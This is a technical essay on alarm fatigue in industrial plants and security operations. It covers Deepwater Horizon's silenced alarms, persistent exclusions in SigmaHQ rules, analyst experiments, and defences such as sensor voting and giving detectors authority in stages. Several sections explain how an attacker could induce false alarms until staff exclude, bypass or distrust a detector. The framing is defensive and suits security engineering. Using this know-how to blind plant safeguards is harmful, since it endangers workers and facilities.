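Operators can also stop responding when alarms arrive more slowly. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from an oil and gas group that studies human performance, reports that operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms before explosions there killed two people in September 1998. They received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes. That rate is poor under the guidelines but far below a flood. During one incident they received 8,500. This case also involved no attacker or machine-learning detector.

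The guidelines measure workload and do not directly measure whether alarms are reliable. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and a learned detector with the false alarm rate Blakely used would add only three false ones. An attacker could raise that to 30 a day without necessarily pushing the console over its limit, but staff would probably have stopped trusting the detector by then.

### Silenced alarms on Deepwater Horizon

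On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 16. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been in "inhibited" mode. The system still monitored the rig for fire and gas, but its sound and light alarms were off, as WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports. When Williams asked why in 2009, he was told that nobody wanted false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. PBS reported that the alarm had been inhibited for a year.

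Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed that this was a safety lapse. In a statement quoted by Fox News, the company said that its detectors were working, and that crew on the bridge monitored them and sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. It also said that too many false alarms could be a safety risk. Williams was suing Transocean, so both sides had an interest in the question.

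The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) repeats Williams's testimony but adds that inhibited detectors still reported gas to the control panel. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* explains that crews inhibit detectors in places such as welding shops, or cabins where shower steam may trigger a smoke detector. Inhibiting a detector was therefore a partial bypass that removed the warning for most of the crew but left it on the bridge.

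The response on the bridge probably mattered more. Several gas alarms appeared there, but nobody sounded the general alarm in time, although the rig's procedures called for it once two gas detectors had activated. Nobody shut down the engines either, and the U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area.

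The shutdown depended on a person because of concern about nuisance trips. According to the National Academies, 13 of the rig's 27 combustible gas detectors triggered automatic responses, such as cutting the power to an area. The other 14, including those for the engine rooms, only raised an alarm. The rig used its engines to hold its position over the well, so stopping them for a false alarm could have been dangerous. The concern was reasonable, but it left the engines without protection if nobody responded.

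The crew had also fully bypassed another system that was meant to cut electrical power if ventilation failed and gas could reach a source of ignition. Williams testified that a supervisor said it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. Williams did not say whether false alarms were the reason.

People can also lose track of a bypass. When auditors inspected the Deepwater Horizon for BP in September 2009, a panel in the drillers' cabin showed several faults and an override on the fire and gas system. The driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about the faults.

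### Exceptions that stay in detection rules

Computer security has better records of how alarms weaken over time, because some teams publish their detection rules and keep every earlier version. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of handwritten rules for finding signs of intrusion in computer logs.

When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which it no longer raises an alert. One rule, for example, raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Each upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus program triggered the rule by removing and recreating its tasks. A maintainer therefore excluded every change made by a machine account, which stopped these false alarms but also meant that the rule would miss the same changes made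 by an intruder using such an account.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a fixed test that compares each version of a rule with the one before. It counts a change as added suppression if the exclusions grew and the set of conditions the rule looks for did not. One of the researchers checked 120 changes by hand without seeing the test's results, and could not settle 27 of them. Among the rest, the check confirmed 83% of the changes that the test had counted as suppression. It also suggested that the test finds about 91% of all suppressions.

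Across 8,234 changes, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions and 37 with fewer. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. About half of the removals came within the first six months, and very few after two years.

The researchers suggest an explanation that they did not test directly, which is that staff usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review. Their data are consistent with this. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only cover for a type of attack as on rules that overlapped with others, although only 71 exclusions were in the first group.

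Many of the exclusions would also be easy to exploit. Of 5,336 exclusions that depended on a file's name or location, an ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% by choosing the right filename. The study did not look for attackers, so it does not show whether anyone has done this.

A public rule collection differs from a plant because its maintainers serve many organisations, which may add or remove exclusions of their own. Good practice in a plant also requires formal approval for alarm changes, which might keep exclusions fewer and better documented. But approval does not guarantee later review. At the Torrance refinery, managers reused a three-year-old exception to the safety rules. Nobody seems to have published how long raised thresholds last on plant detectors, so the SigmaHQ figures are the nearest available evidence.

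### Experiments on false alarms and response

Experiments show that false alarms slow people down, but the evidence that they make people miss real alarms is mixed. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 52 volunteers at a US university, many of them computing students, to act as junior security analysts. Each reviewed a list of alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them, and decided which alarms to pass to a senior analyst and which to dismiss.

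One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 real and 43 false, so 86% of its alarms were false. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right. The medians below exclude one participant who failed an attention check.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% | 0.27 | 0.098 |
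| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% | 0.71 | Below 0.001 |
| Time to review all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | 0.56 | Below 0.001 |

The effect size would be 0 if the groups ranked equally, and 1 if every member of one group scored above every member of the other.

The 40% increase in time is the clearest sign of a change in behaviour. The fall in the share of correct escalations looks larger but is mostly arithmetic. The figures for the first group imply that its members passed on about 21% of false alarms. If the second group had judged alarms in the same way, it would have passed on about 5.8 of its 7 real alarms and 8.9 of its 43 false ones. The share that were real would then be

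5.8 ÷ (5.8 + 8.9) ≈ 39%

which is close to the observed median of 33% and mean of 42%. The second group had many more false alarms to misjudge, and may not have judged them any worse.

The lack of a significant effect on real alarms is weak evidence that no effect exists. The median rose slightly but the mean fell from 78% to 69%, and the measure is coarse because each participant had only seven real alarms. Participants also had to judge every alarm in a session of about an hour, so the experiment could not show whether operators who can ignore alarms would do so after months with a bad detector.

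Layman and Roden summarise several earlier experiments that did find changes in how people responded. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it at roughly those rates. Those who could not check whether an alarm was real tended either to obey every alarm or to ignore them all. Sawyer and Hancock found that people were worse at spotting malicious emails when these were rarer, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

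An experiment by Dutt and colleagues comes closer to the two-stage attack on the turbine, because it separates early experience from later performance. One group trained on a set of alarms where 52% were real, and another on a set where 12% were. Both groups then judged the same new set, where 32% were real. The group that had seen fewer real alarms in training caught fewer threats and mistook more false alarms for real ones. This suggests that a period of mostly false alarms can make people worse at judging later ones, although these participants were judging computer alerts and nobody was attacking them.

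If operators respond to alarms in proportion to how reliable they are, an attacker might make them miss more real alarms by adding false ones. Suppose a detector raises 20 alarms a month, of which 10 are real, and operators cannot tell them apart. They respond to half of them and so miss about 5 real ones. If an attacker adds 20 false alarms a month, only a quarter are real, and operators miss 7 or 8 of the 10. But where only one alarm in 60 is real, as in the base-rate calculation, such operators already ignore nearly all of them, so an attacker has most to gain from a detector that staff still trust.

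### What security analysts report

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, where analysts review alarms from an organisation's computers. Some described false-positive rates close to 99%. They found checking alarms tedious, and the researchers linked the work to burnout.

The analysts also distinguished between two kinds of unwanted alarm. What they called a false alarm has no real security event behind it, while a "benign trigger" correctly matches a rule but is caused by something the organisation has chosen to accept, such as an outdated program it still needs. Benign triggers naturally lead to exclusions, because the analyst knows exactly what to exclude. In the patient form of squealing, an attacker keeps repeating one harmless event and relies on the analyst to exclude it.

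Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed managers and analysts for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and came to a different view. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), they argued that false positives do not significantly affect how these centres operate. They also found that managers and analysts disagreed about how well their own centres worked, so the answer may depend on who is asked. Both studies recorded opinions and did not measure how many real attacks the analysts missed.

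### Slower response, weaker detection and full bypass

No experiment described here exposed plant operators to deliberate false alarms, so we can only infer from these cases what an attacker could achieve. Three outcomes are possible, and they differ in how an attacker might cause them and how long they would last.

| Outcome | What might cause it | Evidence on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Operators respond slowly or not at all | A flood, or weeks of false alarms | Probably ends with the flood, but distrust may last longer |
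| Engineers raise a threshold or add an exclusion | One harmless condition that repeatedly sets off the alarm | 86.7% of SigmaHQ exclusions lasted at least three years |
| Staff bypass the alarm or trip | False alarms that repeatedly stop production or wake people | Until someone restores it, which on Deepwater Horizon had not happened after five years |

An alarm flood is the most reliable of these for the attacker because it doesn't depend on anyone making a decision. It overloads operators, as at Milford Haven, even if they still believe every alarm. But the harmful attack has to happen during the flood, when staff already know something is wrong and may shut the plant down as a precaution.

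Distrust takes longer to build and is harder for an attacker to observe. Operators who ignore one alarm may still respond to the next, especially if a second instrument confirms it.

An attacker can more easily predict the effect of an exclusion or a higher threshold. If engineers exclude the condition that the attacker kept producing, the attacker knows what the detector will now miss. If they raise the threshold instead, the attacker knows this less precisely and may have to test how far the threshold has moved. In both cases the detector still raises other alarms, so it appears to be working.

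A full bypass does the most damage, but an attacker has the least control over it. Staff must first find the alarm so disruptive that they would rather have no alarm. The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon was bypassed after it disturbed people's sleep, and a detector that trips a turbine would be far more disruptive. A plant may also require a manager to approve the bypass, or assign someone to keep watch while the alarm is off. If it does neither, the attacker can wait for months before taking advantage of the bypass.

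One outcome can also lead to another. When operators respond slowly, a manager may ask for fewer alarms, and engineers may then raise the threshold. If the detector still raises too many alarms, they may switch it off. If the plant measured only how quickly operators respond, its results would improve at each step because operators would have fewer alarms to answer.

### Grouping and ranking alarms

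The evidence is strongest for grouping and ranking alarms, though it comes from office networks and testbeds. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that scores each alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine. An alert ranks higher if it is severe, if it is rare, if it does not recur at regular intervals, or if many alerts or many kinds of alert occur close together.

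They tried this on eight sets of recorded alerts and measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. Chance would give 50%. Ranking by severity alone gave 72% on average, and the combined method gave 92%. No analysts took part, so the result shows better ordering but not, directly, less fatigue.

Also, nobody in the recordings was trying to manipulate the ranking. An attacker who repeatedly triggered one kind of alert would make it common, so a later real alert of that kind would rank lower. A burst of many different false alerts would rank high and could push a real one down the list.

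Ranking by a detector's reliability creates a similar opening. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, scores each alert as

score = c + κ × σ × log₁₀(h)

where c is its severity, σ the uncertainty about that severity, κ how cautious the organisation is, and h the confidence in the detection, from just above 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 8, σ is 2 and κ is 1. At a confidence of 0.9 the score is 7.9. If staff base h on past performance and induced false alarms bring it down to 0.1, the score falls to 6.0. The next alarm then ranks below a less severe one from a detector that staff still trust, even if it is real.

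Engineers often begin by repairing or removing the alarms that most often sound without need, known as "bad actors". In a student thesis on one industrial site, Snelgar identified improvements to the worst alarms over six months that could cut the alarm rate by 40%. This work is worth doing, and fewer and better-ranked alarms might have helped at Milford Haven. But an attacker can turn a useful alarm into a bad actor. Engineers should therefore find out why an alarm sounds so often before changing it, because frequency alone does not prove that it is faulty.

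### Bypasses that expire and exclusions that someone reviews

Many control systems let an operator "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited time and then restores it automatically. The IChemE Safety Centre lists the number of shelved alarms among the measures a plant should monitor. A time limit on a bypass would stop one night's decision from lasting five years, though it would not prevent an attack during the bypass. The limit works only if renewing the bypass makes the operator reconsider it rather than just press the same button again.

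Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also propose expiry dates for exclusions. They did not test whether these work, but they found that exclusions without expiry dates are rarely removed. The high rate of early removals suggests setting the first review within a few months, while someone still remembers the reason for the exclusion.

Reviewing every exclusion may be impractical, so they suggest starting with those that are broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. In SigmaHQ, this reduced 5,336 file-related exclusions to 657 to review first. Another 984 were narrow and required special privileges to exploit, so reviewers could leave them alone. A plant could apply the same test by asking how much of the process an exclusion covers and whether an attacker could trigger it by falsifying a single reading.

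Staff also need to see what is switched off. A list of active bypasses at each shift change, with a reason, an owner and an end date for each, would address the problem auditors found in the drillers' cabin. For a bypassed trip, the list should also name whatever protects the equipment in the meantime.

### Treating a sudden rise as a possible attack

Nobody seems to have tested whether staff can recognise an induced rise in false alarms, but a plant can at least work out when a rise is unlikely to be chance. If false alarms arrived independently at an average of three a day, ten or more in one day would happen about once every two and a half years. In practice, false alarms often come in bunches, so engineers should use the plant's own records to decide how many in a day would be suspicious.

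A daily limit would miss a patient attacker. If someone added two false alarms a day, the daily total would reach ten on only about 3% of days. But the expected weekly total would rise from 21 to 35, about three standard deviations above normal. Counting by week as well as by day, and separately for each alarm, would make this kind of attack harder to hide.

Most such rises will have ordinary causes, such as a failing sensor or a change in the weather. Whatever the cause, the first check is to compare the reading that caused the alarm with one from an independent instrument, preferably one that does not use the same network. If the readings disagree, someone should find out whether the sensor is faulty or its signal has been altered. Until then, staff should not raise the threshold, add an exclusion or bypass the alarm unless another device or a person is watching for the same danger.

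## The Tennessee Eastman reactor: limiting what a false alarm can do

Good control-room habits reduce the harm from false alarms, but they depend on people. Engineers can also limit the harm in advance by choosing how the plant responds to an alarm. Cárdenas and colleagues tested one such response on a simulated chemical reactor, a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, which researchers often use to test control methods. Their anomaly detector uses a model that comes from the simulation's equations rather than from machine learning. The false alarms in their test arose by chance, without an attacker.

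### Replacing a suspect reading

Three sensors on the reactor measure the flow of liquid product, the pressure, and the share of one ingredient in the purged gas. The purge valve normally keeps the pressure below the 3,000-kilopascal limit. Once that valve is fully open, another controller adjusts a feed instead.

When the researchers made the pressure sensor report its lowest possible value, the controller closed the purge valve to compensate, and the true pressure passed the limit of 3,000 kilopascals after about 20 hours. False readings from either of the other two sensors never pushed the pressure past the limit.

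The detector keeps a separate running total of errors (CUSUM) for each sensor. When a total exceeds its threshold, the system sends the controller the model's estimate instead of that sensor's readings. The reactor keeps running, and an operator has time to investigate.

The response worked well against a crude attack in which the sensor reported half the true pressure. Without it, the pressure reached 3,000 kilopascals at hour 23.2 of the simulation. With it, the detector acted at hour 10.7 and the pressure stayed within the limit.

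### The cost of acting on a false alarm

To see what the response would do when nothing was wrong, the researchers ran the reactor 1,000 times without an attack, for 40 simulated hours each time. There were no false alarms at the normal thresholds, so they cut all three to a tenth of their normal values and repeated the runs.

| Thresholds | Sensor that raised the alarm | False alarms | Average pressure (kPa) | Highest pressure (kPa) |
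|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0 | 2,700 | 2,757 |
| One tenth | Product flow | 61 | 2,710 | 2,779 |
| One tenth | Pressure | 106 | 2,705 | 2,794 |
| One tenth | Gas composition | 53 | 2,706 | 2,776 |

The highest pressure after a false alarm was 37 kilopascals above the highest in ordinary running, and still 206 below the limit. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 2,779, but its table has 2,794.)

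The 220 false alarms came in 40,000 simulated hours, or about one every 182 hours. If each had tripped the reactor, it would have stopped about 48 times a year, which no plant would accept. With the milder response, the same detector settings led to only a small rise in pressure. An engineer who limits the harm from each false alarm can therefore use a lower detection threshold, which catches attacks sooner.

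Cárdenas and colleagues report the pressure after a false alarm but not any lost product or wasted gas. Their model is accurate only near the reactor's usual operating conditions, so its estimates might be poor during a start-up. They describe the response as a temporary measure until a person takes over, and think the takeover could wait a couple of hours at this reactor.

### What an induced alarm would do to the reactor

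The researchers did not try inducing false alarms, but the design suggests that an attacker who falsifies the pressure badly enough to raise an alarm would also cause the controller to discard the false value. Crude tampering would therefore no longer mislead the controller for long.

The attacker has still deprived the controller of the true pressure. The estimate may not follow a pressure change caused by something else, such as a fault the model doesn't include. In a related test, the researchers cut off a sensor for 20 hours, so the controller kept using its last reading. The pressure never exceeded 2,900 kilopascals in 20 runs, which is some reassurance, but nothing else went wrong in those runs.

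A short attack could also have a long effect, because the published formula does not reset the running total after an alarm. Halving the reported pressure creates an error of about 1,350 kilopascals, so every false reading adds about 1,346 to the total. When the tampering stops, the total can fall by at most the allowance of 4.1 per reading. Each false reading after the alarm would therefore keep the true pressure from the controller for at least another 328 readings, and probably many more, since the allowance is only just above the average error. Resetting the total would shorten the delay, but would also briefly let false readings back in if the attack continued.

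### A defence that stops everything

In *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018) propose a much stronger response. They describe a plant as a set of states and a set of events, such as a valve opening, that move it from one state to another. A supervisor permits or forbids the events it can control. An attacker may override the supervisor's commands, erase genuine sensor events or insert false ones.

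A detection module compares the observed events with those that are possible in normal operation. Once an attack is certain, the module permanently disables every controllable event. The plant may still reach an unsafe state through uncontrollable events, so Carvalho and colleagues also give a procedure for checking in advance whether disabling the controllable ones is enough. They illustrate the method with a traffic control system and do not use machine learning.

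If the model matches the plant, this detector cannot raise a false alarm by chance, because it is triggered only by a sequence of events that could not occur without an attack. But it offers little protection against someone who wants a shutdown, since obvious tampering is enough to make the defence stop the plant. The analysis excludes this attacker by assuming that anyone inserting sensor events chooses ones that are possible under the supervisor's model.

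Disabling everything might also be dangerous in a chemical reactor. If the disabled events include opening the purge valve and gas keeps flowing in, the pressure will rise. Engineers should discover this in the advance check, and would then need another response. Carvalho and colleagues call their strategy simple and conservative, and leave finer responses to later work.

One induced alarm would probably leave the Tennessee Eastman reactor running on an estimate, while the same alarm under the stronger defence would stop production until someone restarted it. The stronger defence makes sense where stopping is safe and an undetected attack could do harm quickly. It suits this reactor poorly because the reactor takes hours to become dangerous.

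### Voting between channels

Engineers have long used voting between two or three sensors to prevent nuisance trips. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives approximate formulas for the common schemes, using these quantities:

- λ is how often one channel calls for a trip without need, per year.
- d is how often one channel fails in a hidden way that would stop it responding to a real demand, per year.
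- β is the share of failures with a common cause that affects all the channels at once.
- R is the time needed to repair a channel after a visible failure, in years.
- T is the time between tests that reveal hidden failures, in years.

| Scheme | Nuisance trips a year | Chance of missing a real demand |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | λ | dT ÷ 2 |
| One out of two | 2λ | ((1 − β)dT)² ÷ 3 + βdT ÷ 2 |
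| Two out of two | 2(1 − β)²λ²R + βλ | dT |
| Two out of three | 6(1 − β)²λ²R + βλ | ((1 − β)dT)² + βdT ÷ 2 |

In a two-out-of-three system without common-cause failures, the first channel failure occurs at a rate of 3λ. A trip follows only if one of the other two channels also fails before the repair, which has a chance of about 2λR. The trip rate is therefore about 6λ²R, the product of the two. The βλ term adds the failures that affect every channel together.

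This example uses invented numbers. Each channel signals an unneeded trip once in 10 years and has a hidden failure once in 50 years. Staff test the channels every year and repair a visible failure in 0.01 years (about 88 hours). Five per cent of failures have a common cause. The last two columns show how many channels an attacker would need to control.

| Scheme | One nuisance trip in | Misses one real demand in | Channels needed to cause a trip | Channels needed to block one |
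|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10 years | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| One out of two | 5 years | 1,600 | 1 | 2 |
| Two out of two | 193 years | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 180 years | 1,200 | 2 | 2 |

Two-out-of-two voting gives the fewest nuisance trips but misses twice as many real demands as a single channel. One-out-of-two voting misses fewer real demands but causes more nuisance trips. Two-out-of-three voting keeps both low but needs a third channel. These figures cover only the sensors and their signals, and a sticking shut-off valve would add to the missed demands.

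Common causes account for about 90% of the remaining nuisance trips in the two-out-of-three scheme, so the result depends heavily on β. It also depends on the formula used. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, compares published methods, one of which doubles the common-cause term for two out of three. That would reduce the 180 years to about 100.

Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that tripped even though its safety system required two of three controllers to agree. One controller developed an internal fault and fell out of step with the others over about ten minutes. It then switched off its outputs, as designed, which forced all the safety channels to their safe values. The log recorded fire, gas and emergency-button signals at the same moment, although there was no emergency. The article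 attributes the trip to the faulty controller, not to an attacker or a learned detector. The formulas apply to channels that fail independently, but here one controller's failure affected all of them.

### When one false value reaches every channel

Lundteigen and Rausand count "false demands" separately from channel failures. A flame detector may respond to reflected sunlight, for example, or to a real flame from welding. The same light may reach several detectors and cause them all to vote to trip. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula therefore adds the full rate of false demands to the nuisance-trip rate, whatever the voting scheme.

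An attacker who can falsify data on a path that all the channels share creates the same situation. The three sensors may be separate, but their readings might pass through one network switch or one database. Suppose the attacker uses this path to cause one trip a month. The single channel then produces 12.1 nuisance trips a year and two-out-of-three voting produces just over 12.0, so voting removes almost none of them.

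An attacker with the same access can also keep all the schemes from tripping during a real emergency by holding every reading at a normal value.

Controlling only one of the three channels is less useful to an attacker but still weakens the system. If the attacker makes that channel call for a trip continuously, a nuisance signal from either of the others is enough to stop the plant, and the expected rate of such shutdowns rises from one in 180 years to one in 5 years. If the attacker holds the channel at normal instead, both of the others must call for a trip to stop the plant, and the system misses one real demand in 50. Staff can limit either effect by noticing that the channels disagree and repairing the one that differs.

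Voting among learned models has a similar weakness if they all read the same data. In the padding test by Moon and colleagues, thousands of false alarms still occurred when four of ten models had to agree.

*Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, makes the general point that past failure rates do not apply to a safeguard that an attacker can reach through a digital connection, because those rates describe equipment that nobody was trying to disable. It recommends giving such a safeguard "no or low credit" when analysing an attack. An analyst can still use failure rates for safeguards beyond the attacker's reach, such as a mechanical relief valve.

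The voting table's figure of 1 in 1,200 is therefore a reasonable estimate for random faults, but it does not apply to an attack on a shared path. Moving one sensor to a separate path would help against such an attack if the scheme could not trip without that sensor, while adding a fourth sensor to the shared path would not. However, the separate sensor's failure could then block a real trip, which is also the drawback of two-out-of-two voting.

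### Giving a learned detector authority in stages

A plant need not choose between a detector that only raises alarms and one that can stop everything. Engineers could let it take stronger action as the evidence grows. The following arrangement is a proposal, not a tested system:

1. **Notify.** The detector alerts an operator and shows which readings caused the alarm.
2. **Confirm.** The system compares the suspect reading with an independent measurement.
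3. **Reduce.** The plant moves to a state with less production and a larger safety margin.
4. **Trip.** The plant stops if the independent measurement also indicates danger, or if the reduced state does not bring the process back within its limits.

The safety instrumented system stays separate throughout and can trip the plant at any stage without waiting for the detector.

| Stage | An attacker who wants a shutdown | An attacker who wants to delay a needed trip |
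|---|---|---|
| Notify | Must persuade a person to order it | Can hide a real alarm among false ones |
| Confirm | Must also falsify the independent measurement | Can hold that measurement at normal, or cut it off |
| Reduce | Gets only a partial loss of production | Can use up time while the danger grows |
| Trip | Must keep the evidence consistent until the end | Must also defeat the safety instrumented system |

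Notification alone is weak protection against delay, because operators already miss some alarms and an attacker can make them miss more. The later stages should therefore start automatically if nobody responds within a set time.

Requiring confirmation from an independent measurement does the most to stop an attacker who wants a shutdown. At the budgeted rate of three false alarms a day, or 1,095 a year, only about one a year would be confirmed if the measurement wrongly agreed with one in 1,000. This works only if the measurement is independent, and Goteti's requirements for a protection layer are a useful test of that. The measurement should be physically separate from the other layers, use a different kind of technology, and share few causes of failure with them. A pressure gauge wired straight to the control room might meet these requirements, but a second reading from the same network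 would not.

Requiring confirmation is a form of two-out-of-two voting, so it causes missed trips. If the detector catches 90% of dangerous conditions and the independent measurement confirms 99% of those, the pair catches about 89%. That loss is acceptable because the safety instrumented system remains in place, but it would not be worth accepting if the detector replaced an existing trip.

The hardest choice is what to do when the independent measurement is missing. If the system trips, an attacker can cause a shutdown by raising an alarm and cutting one cable. Cutting the same cable can block a needed trip if the system waits instead. Moving to the reduced state is a sensible compromise because it adds some safety with limited disruption.

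The production lost to a false alarm can be small if the plant slows down instead of shutting down. Suppose a false alarm makes a plant run at 80% of normal output for four hours. That loses the equivalent of 0.8 hours of production, while a three-day shutdown loses 72. An attacker would have to cause 90 such alarms to match the loss from one shutdown, and each alarm would give staff another chance to notice the attack.

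The reduced state must not depend on the reading in doubt. In the Tennessee Eastman reactor, an engineer might lower the target pressure to gain a larger margin. But if the sensor reports half the true pressure, the reading will still be below the new target, and the controller will keep restricting flow through the purge valve. Cutting the feeds, or controlling the pressure from the model's estimate, would be safer. Engineers also need to analyse the reduced state as carefully as normal operation, because the accident at Torrance began in a standby state.

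All four stages have to fit between detection and harm. In the crude attack on the reactor, the alarm came 12.5 hours before the pressure would have reached its limit. Half an hour for the operator, half an hour for confirmation and two hours in the reduced state would leave 9.5 hours. A subtler attack might push the pressure much closer to the limit before the detector raised an alarm, so the system should skip stages when the independent measurement is already close to the limit.

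Many processes are too fast for an operator to confirm an alarm first. A generator can overheat within seconds, and a line relay acts within a fraction of a second. For such equipment, engineers would have to automate the confirmation or not let the learned detector trip the equipment.

### What the standards require

The main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to Ye, it requires engineers to specify the maximum acceptable rate of nuisance trips for each safety function. IEC's (2026) February document set still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment, so the requirement appears to be unchanged.

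The requirement is easy to neglect. Neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508, the general standard behind it, gives a formula for the rate of nuisance trips. IEC 61508 also classes failures that cause unneeded trips as "safe failures", because they normally leave the equipment in a safe state. Ye finds that safety engineers therefore tend to concentrate on missed trips. But Ye gives two safety reasons for limiting nuisance trips, the risk of a bypass and the risk of errors during a restart.

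An engineer could meet the requirement on paper and still have a plant that an attacker can stop every week, because the usual calculation uses equipment failure rates, which do not include induced trips. If a learned detector trips the plant through the ordinary control system, the calculation may not include its trips at all. Operators who let a detector trip the plant should also set a limit on those trips and count every one, whatever the cause.

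Standards for AI in safety functions are less developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The staged arrangement is closer to the second case, because a conventional system makes the final decision. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, describes a draft that discusses in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The comment period for the part containing examples closed in April 2026.

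### Guidance from 2025

The report by Wright and colleagues belongs to a programme called cyber-informed engineering, which uses plant design, as well as computer security, to limit the physical damage an attacker can do. They compared six methods of hazard analysis with the programme's twelve principles. STPA, the method behind STPA-Sec, matched seven, the most of any, but they found that it gives no explicit guidance on malicious attackers and that analysts may assume the safety controls will work. They suggest assigning people specifically to investigate how far someone could manipulate those controls. For a voting system, that would mean tracing every reading from the sensor to the trip and marking each point where one intruder could change all the readings.

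*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that mistaken alarms from AI could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and could distract operators into further errors. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance, which is voluntary.

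Several of CISA's recommendations fit the staged arrangement. It advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, train staff to check AI output against other sensors, and compare the expected number of false positives with how often real events occur. In a generator maintenance example, one requirement is that false alarms be rare and give operators enough context to act on. CISA also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

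The guidance lists mistaken alarms and deliberate manipulation as separate risks, but an induced false alarm is both. CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning to conventional systems, for example when an AI system's performance falls too low. That is sensible if the model has become outdated. But an attacker could induce false alarms until the detector's measured performance crosses the threshold, and the plant would then bypass the detector under its own rules. Before returning to conventional systems, staff should check whether the readings behind those alarms were genuine, and any bypass in the meantime should have an expiry date.
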